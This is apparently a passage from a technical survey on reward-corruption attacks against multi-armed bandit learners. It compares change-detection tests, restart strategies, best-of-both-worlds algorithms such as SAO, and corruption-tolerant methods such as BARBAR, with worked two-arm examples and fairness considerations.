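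An attacker cannot disguise the attack by lowering every arm equally, because that leaves the ranking unchanged. It could lower A by 0.7 and B by 0.2, to means of 0.1 and 0.3, to make the change look more like a seasonal one. But the learner would then pull B in nearly every round, so lowering B would add about 2,000 to the total amount the attacker subtracts from rewards over 10,000 rounds, and A would still have fallen by 0.5 more than B.

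This check cannot distinguish an attack on A from an article that has become stale. The direction of the shifts helps more when there are many arms. If the target is the worst of ten arms, the attacker has to lower the rewards of the other nine. If those nine changed naturally and independently, each as likely to rise as to fall, they would all fall only once in 512 cases. However, a shared cause can also lower every arm but one, such as a fault in a server that handles only those nine articles.

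Besson and colleagues distinguish changes that affect all arms from changes that affect only a few, but they do so to model natural changes. None of the bandit experiments described so far mixed natural changes with attacks, so they give no error rates for either sign. To check either sign, the learner also needs new rewards from arms it may have stopped pulling.

### Restarting

Most learners built for changing rewards respond to an alarm by discarding old data. Besson and colleagues' algorithm, GLR-klUCB, has a local version that erases the record of the arm that caused the alarm and a global version that erases the records of all arms. M-UCB restarts globally and CUSUM-UCB locally. Global restarts suit changes that affect every arm, since a local restart would leave the other arms with outdated averages until each had its own alarm. If only one arm has changed, a global restart also discards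 good data from the other arms. Besson and colleagues proved slightly stronger regret bounds for the global version of GLR-klUCB, and both versions did well in their simulations.

A learner that restarts trusts the newer rewards over the older ones, which is a mistake if the change was tampering. In case 1, the likelihood ratio scan raises an alarm at the first or second tampered reward. If the learner then erases A's record, later rewards from A will average 0.3. The new record will look stationary around 0.3, so no later test on that record can detect the tampering, and the attack becomes an instance of case 2.

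The restart also reduces the total alteration the attacker needs by more than four-fifths, even when the monitor detects the attack almost at once. Without a restart, the attacker had to overcome 100 genuine rewards, which took alterations totalling 75. The restart discards those rewards, and the learner turns to B within a few pulls. It pulls A only about 21 more times in 10,000 rounds, so the alterations total about 12.

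Keeping the old data instead would be right for tampering and wrong for a natural decline. If A's true mean is still 0.8, moving to B loses 0.3 per round. If A has really fallen to 0.3, staying with A loses 0.2 per round. Let $q$ be the probability that the change came from tampering. Staying with A is the better choice when

$$0.3\,q > 0.2\,(1-q),$$

or when $q$ exceeds 40%. With the 3% in the example above, restarting is better on average, even though it gives any real attacker what it wants. A few verified rewards from A would settle the matter.

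An attacker can also trigger alarms to make the learner discard good data. Suppose there are ten arms with noise of 0.1, and the best arm's average reward is 0.3 higher than that of the other nine. Lowering a single reward from the best arm by 0.8 nearly always triggers the scan. If the attacker does this once every thousand rounds and each alarm causes a global restart, the learner has to find the best arm again each time, which adds about 19 to its regret. Over a million rounds, the regret is nearly 19,000 instead of 37, while the attacker changes rewards by a total of only 800.

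Local restarts would limit this damage because the learner would lose only the best arm's record. The learner next tries any arm without a record, so a few genuine rewards would soon restore the average. A defender could also archive the old records instead of deleting them. If the rewards after a restart match the archived average, the alarm came from a temporary disturbance and the learner can restore the old data.

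GLR-klUCB has a further cost after each alarm. To avoid needing the number of changes in advance, it raises the share of forced pulls as alarms accumulate. With $K$ arms and $k-1$ alarms so far, the share is

$$p_k = c\,\sqrt{\frac{k K \ln T}{T}},$$

where the designer chooses the constant $c$. Three alarms double it. For two arms, 10,000 rounds and $c = 1$, it rises from 4.3% to 8.6%, whether the alarms came from real changes or from somebody provoking them.

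### Switching to an algorithm for arbitrary rewards

After an alarm, a learner can also stop assuming that rewards are stationary. *The best of both worlds* (Bubeck and Slivkins, 2012) presents an algorithm called SAO (Stochastic and Adversarial Optimal), which starts by assuming stationary rewards and checks that assumption as it runs. If a check fails, it switches permanently to Exp3.P, a randomised algorithm whose guarantee holds for any sequence of rewards between 0 and 1. Randomness is necessary because an adversary that knows a deterministic learner's rule can choose rewards that make the learner's regret grow in proportion to $T$.

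The checks compare two estimates of each arm's reward. If $r_s$ is the reward in round $s$ and $p_{i,s}$ is the probability with which the learner chose arm $i$ in that round, the estimates after $t$ rounds are

$$\hat H_i = \frac{1}{N_i(t)}\sum_{s:\,I_s=i} r_s, \qquad \tilde H_i = \frac{1}{t}\sum_{s:\,I_s=i} \frac{r_s}{p_{i,s}}.$$

The first is the ordinary running average. The second, $\tilde H_i$, divides each reward by the probability with which the learner chose the arm in that round, so a reward of 0.6 received at a probability of 5% counts as 12. This makes up for the rounds in which the learner chose another arm, and $\tilde H_i$ therefore estimates what the arm would have averaged if the learner had pulled it every round.

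With stationary rewards, both estimates approach the arm's mean. They differ if the rewards change while the selection probability is changing. In the simplified version for two arms, the learner chooses each arm half the time until one has a clear lead. If that takes $\tau$ rounds, it then picks the apparently worse arm with probability $\tau/(2t)$ in round $t$. Suppose that arm's mean rises from 0.2 to 0.8 just as exploration ends. By round $10\tau$, the weighted estimate is about 0.74, while the running average is about 0.62 because the learner pulled the arm more often in early rounds.

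The simplified algorithm leaves exploration when the gap between the weighted estimates reaches $24C/\sqrt{t}$, where $C = 12 \ln T$. After that, it makes three checks in every round:

- The preferred arm's lead must stay between $8C/\sqrt\tau$ and $40C/\sqrt\tau$, or between one third and five thirds of the lead required to end exploration.
- The preferred arm's two estimates must agree to within $6C/\sqrt{t}$.
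- The other arm's two estimates must agree to within $6C/\sqrt{\tau}$.

The lead needs an upper limit because the learner set its schedule for revisiting the worse arm according to the original gap. If the gap grows, those visits lose more reward than planned, even though the larger lead appears to confirm the learner's choice.

These checks limit regret even if the rewards are not stationary. With high probability, the weighted estimates are close to the average reward each arm would have given if played in every round. While the checks hold, the running averages are close to the weighted estimates, so the learner's total reward cannot be far below that of the better arm. Bubeck and Slivkins proved that for $K$ arms the full algorithm has regret of order $K \log K \log^2 T/\Delta$ on stationary rewards, where $\Delta$ is the smallest gap, and of order $\sqrt{KT}$ on arbitrary rewards, apart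 from logarithmic factors.

SAO checks only for changes that could make it exceed its regret bound. While it chooses both arms half the time, the weighted estimate is the running average multiplied by $2N_i(t)/t$, which is close to 1, so the two agree even if the arm's rewards collapse. In the two-arm example, the full algorithm would keep choosing A and B equally often in any run shorter than about 150,000 rounds, so it would not detect case 1 within 10,000 rounds. Bubeck and Slivkins call their solution a theoretical proof of concept and say a practical one would need more work.

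Another weakness is that the switch is permanent. If an attacker makes one check fail and then leaves, the learner stays on an algorithm whose guaranteed regret grows like $\sqrt T$ instead of a power of $\log T$. Bubeck and Slivkins suggest future work on rewards that are adversarial for a few short periods and stationary otherwise.

### What a guarantee for arbitrary rewards covers

*Amazing progress in adversarially robust stochastic multi-armed bandits* (2019), a blog post about this line of research, describes SAO's aim in newer terms as a stochastic bandit robust to adversarial examples. This robustness is narrower than it may appear. In the adversarial model, regret is

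$$\max_i \sum_{t=1}^{T} g_{i,t} - \sum_{t=1}^{T} g_{I_t,t},$$

where $g_{i,t}$ is the reward that the learner would receive from arm $i$ in round $t$. The guarantee treats these numbers as the learner's real earnings, however erratically they change.

In case 2, a learner that always chooses B has almost no regret by this measure, and Exp3.P would move towards B just as UCB1 does. Niss and Tewari note that Exp3 and its relatives have no guarantee for regret measured on the true rewards. In this literature, *adversarial* means that the environment may change in the worst possible way. The term does not cover someone falsifying the record of rewards.

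*Nearly Minimax Optimal Regret for Adversarial Linear Bandits with Strong Corruptions* (2026) makes the same distinction between tampering and real change for linear bandits whose true rewards also change adversarially. Tampering must be treated separately there because regret is still counted on the clean rewards, and because alterations that depend on the chosen action need not fit any linear model.

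### Waiting for enough evidence

*When May a Bandit Leave Its Anchor?* (Gulati, Wang and Au, 2026) limits how often a learner abandons a trusted policy by mistake. The default policy is a form of Thompson sampling for clicks that uses each arm's whole history. A second estimate uses only about the last 200 rounds, and the learner can use it for an arm only after there is enough evidence that the arm has changed.

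The evidence comes from an e-process, a running score that starts at 1 and, if the null hypothesis holds, reaches $1/\delta$ with probability at most $\delta$ over the whole run. For a possible change at pull $s$ of an arm with $n$ rewards, the method computes

$$L_s = \frac{m(X_1,\dots,X_{s-1})\; m(X_s,\dots,X_n)}{m(X_1,\dots,X_n)},$$

where $m$ is the probability of a stretch of clicks and non-clicks, averaged over all click rates from 0 to 1. The ratio is large when two click rates explain the record much better than one. Checking every $s$ would be slow, so the method uses positions that grow by about 25% each time and takes a weighted average of the results. An arm gains permission when its score reaches $K/\alpha$, and the probability that any arm ever gains it on stationary rewards is at most $\alpha$.

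Suppose A's click rate falls from 80% to 30% after 100 pulls. With two arms and $\alpha = 0.05$, if we ignore noise, the learner gets permission after about 35 more pulls. The likelihood ratio scan with its recommended threshold would need 25.

The guarantee holds on average over problems in which every arm's click rate is drawn uniformly between 0 and 1. It may not hold for a particular set of rates, so a site whose articles all have click rates of a few per cent cannot rely on it. In 1,820 simulated stationary problems, only one arm gained permission.

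Gulati and colleagues tested their method on changing rewards against a version that could use recent rewards without permission. Requiring permission reduced regret by 28% across 16,380 simulated problems but raised it by 8% in a second set based on earlier papers. A likelihood ratio rule without a proven error bound did about as well in both sets.

Permission to use an arm's recent rewards is permanent, but a separate score limits their influence when they agree with the long history. A provoked alarm would therefore do less lasting damage than it does in SAO. If tampering continues after an arm has permission, however, its recent false rewards can affect the learner's choices, as they do after a restart. The method also doesn't force exploration, so the learner is not guaranteed to get enough new rewards from an arm under attack. Gulati and colleagues studied ordinary changes and did not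 test tampering.

### Tolerating corruption without detecting it

Another group of algorithms never decides whether an attack is under way. They limit the loss in terms of a corruption budget

$$C = \sum_{t=1}^{T} \max_i |\tilde r_{i,t} - r_{i,t}|,$$

where $r_{i,t}$ is the true reward that arm $i$ would give in round $t$ and $\tilde r_{i,t}$ is the altered one. This counts the largest planned alteration in every round, even if the learner pulls a different arm.

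Lykouris and colleagues introduced this approach in 2018 with an algorithm that runs several layers of arm elimination. In their regret bound, $C$ multiplies a term that grows with $T$, according to *Robust and Computationally Efficient Linear Contextual Bandits under Adversarial Corruption* (2026). In 2019, Gupta and colleagues obtained a bound in which $C$ is only added to the ordinary regret, using BARBAR, an algorithm that never eliminates an arm completely. This form of bound has become the standard for later work. Some growth of regret in proportion to $C$ is unavoidable.

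*Robust Decentralized Multi-armed Bandits* (Hu, Wang and Chen, 2026) extends BARBAR to networks of learners that share data. In each epoch, the algorithm plans to pull each arm a number of times proportional to $1/\hat\Delta^2$, up to a limit, where $\hat\Delta$ is the arm's estimated shortfall in the previous epoch. False rewards distort these estimates, but every arm keeps producing data, and the number of extra pulls they cause halves with each later epoch. The total damage therefore stays proportional to the corruption $C$. Each learner also discards the highest and lowest averages that its neighbours report. If the share of corrupted neighbours stays below a limit set in advance, the bound does not depend on $C$.

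The protection against small attacks is valuable. In case 2, alterations totalling 10 made a UCB learner lose nearly 3,000 in true reward over 10,000 rounds. With an additive bound, alterations of that size add only a constant multiple of 10 to the limit on the loss. But an attacker who is ready to lower A by 0.5 in every round has a budget of 5,000 by this measure. The learner could lose only 3,000 by always choosing B, so the bound then gives no useful guarantee.

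The constants in Hu and colleagues' algorithm are also large enough that, for a single learner in the two-arm example, the first epoch lasts about 10,100 rounds. The learner would therefore choose both arms equally often for the whole run. As in the design by Lykouris and colleagues, the attacker must also fix the alterations before the learner chooses an arm.

If the attacker sees the choice first, a learner that does not know $C$ must trade low regret on clean data against robustness to corruption. *A Jointly Efficient and Near-Optimal Algorithm for Heteroskedastic Generalized Linear Bandits* (2026) describes a 2022 result for linear bandits with $d$ features. If a learner's regret on clean data is always at most $R$, and $R$ grows more slowly than $T$, corruption of order $R/d$ can force regret proportional to $T$. A designer who knows an upper limit on $C$ can build it into the algorithm,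 but a limit that is too high may increase regret.

Niss and Tewari assume a limit on the proportion of altered rewards instead of their total size. Their learner discards the most extreme rewards from each arm before averaging, so a few enormous alterations do little harm. But if up to 10% of an arm's rewards may be false and the noise is 0.1, the proven error limit for the trimmed average is still above 0.37 after 10,000 rounds, more than A's lead of 0.3. In case 2, every reward from A is false, so trimming cannot help.

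Some algorithms for both stationary and arbitrary rewards also tolerate corruption without testing for it. Seldin and Slivkins (2014), in *One Practical Algorithm for Both Stochastic and Adversarial Bandits*, modified Exp3 by giving each arm its own exploration rate. They report that regret remains logarithmic if contamination reduces the gap by no more than half on average. In the two-arm example, that allows an average reduction of 0.15.

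*A Blackbox Approach to Best of Both Worlds in Bandits and Beyond* (Dann, Wei and Zimmert, 2023) gives a general method for building such algorithms. In several settings, the part of the regret due to corruption grows only with $\sqrt C$ when regret is measured on the altered rewards. Regret measured on the true rewards can be larger by an amount proportional to $C$, so this result does not contradict the unavoidable linear growth in $C$.

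An algorithm can also have low regret and still harm the people whose work the arms represent. Zhang and Wang (2026), in *Attack-Resistant Uniform Fairness for Linear and Smooth Contextual Bandits*, study platforms that choose which creator's video to show each viewer. They call a choice fair if the platform favours one creator over another only when that creator's true expected reward is higher. If two creators have the same expected reward, always showing one of them adds no regret, so a small amount of corruption can cause persistent unfairness without changing how fast regret grows.

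Zhang and Wang's robust algorithm for linear rewards keeps choices fair with regret of order $\log^2 T + C$, and they prove that no fair algorithm can improve on this regret by more than a constant factor. The designer must set the algorithm's exploration and comparisons to suit the amount of manipulation they expect.

### What a test adds

Tolerant algorithms can be much simpler than those that test and switch. SAO tests several properties of every arm in every round and adjusts its selection probabilities to keep those tests reliable. Abbasi-Yadkori, Bartlett and colleagues (2018), in *Best of both worlds*, write that algorithms based on such tests are "usually cumbersome and complex", and credit the point to Seldin and Slivkins. Their own algorithm, which looks for the best arm instead of minimising regret along the way, uses one rule throughout. It ranks the arms by estimated reward and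 chooses them with probabilities proportional to $1, \tfrac12, \tfrac13$ and so on. It does not defend against false rewards, though, because it aims to find the arm with the highest total received reward, including any corruption.

The objection is strongest when the test alone determines how the learner behaves. In SAO, a single failed check permanently changes the algorithm, and in GLR-klUCB, a single alarm erases data. A monitor that only notifies an operator, such as the running-average test, can be much simpler.

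An alarm also gives the operator a reason to look for the cause. A tolerant learner may perform well while a broken click log or an intruder goes unnoticed for months, but the learner's guarantee weakens as the corruption accumulates. An operator who gets an alarm can verify some rewards, repair the log or shut the intruder out.

A defender can combine detection with a tolerant algorithm, which limits the loss from alterations too small or too recent to trigger an alarm. Tolerant algorithms like BARBAR never abandon an arm, so they also supply the monitor with new rewards from arms that UCB1 would rarely pull.
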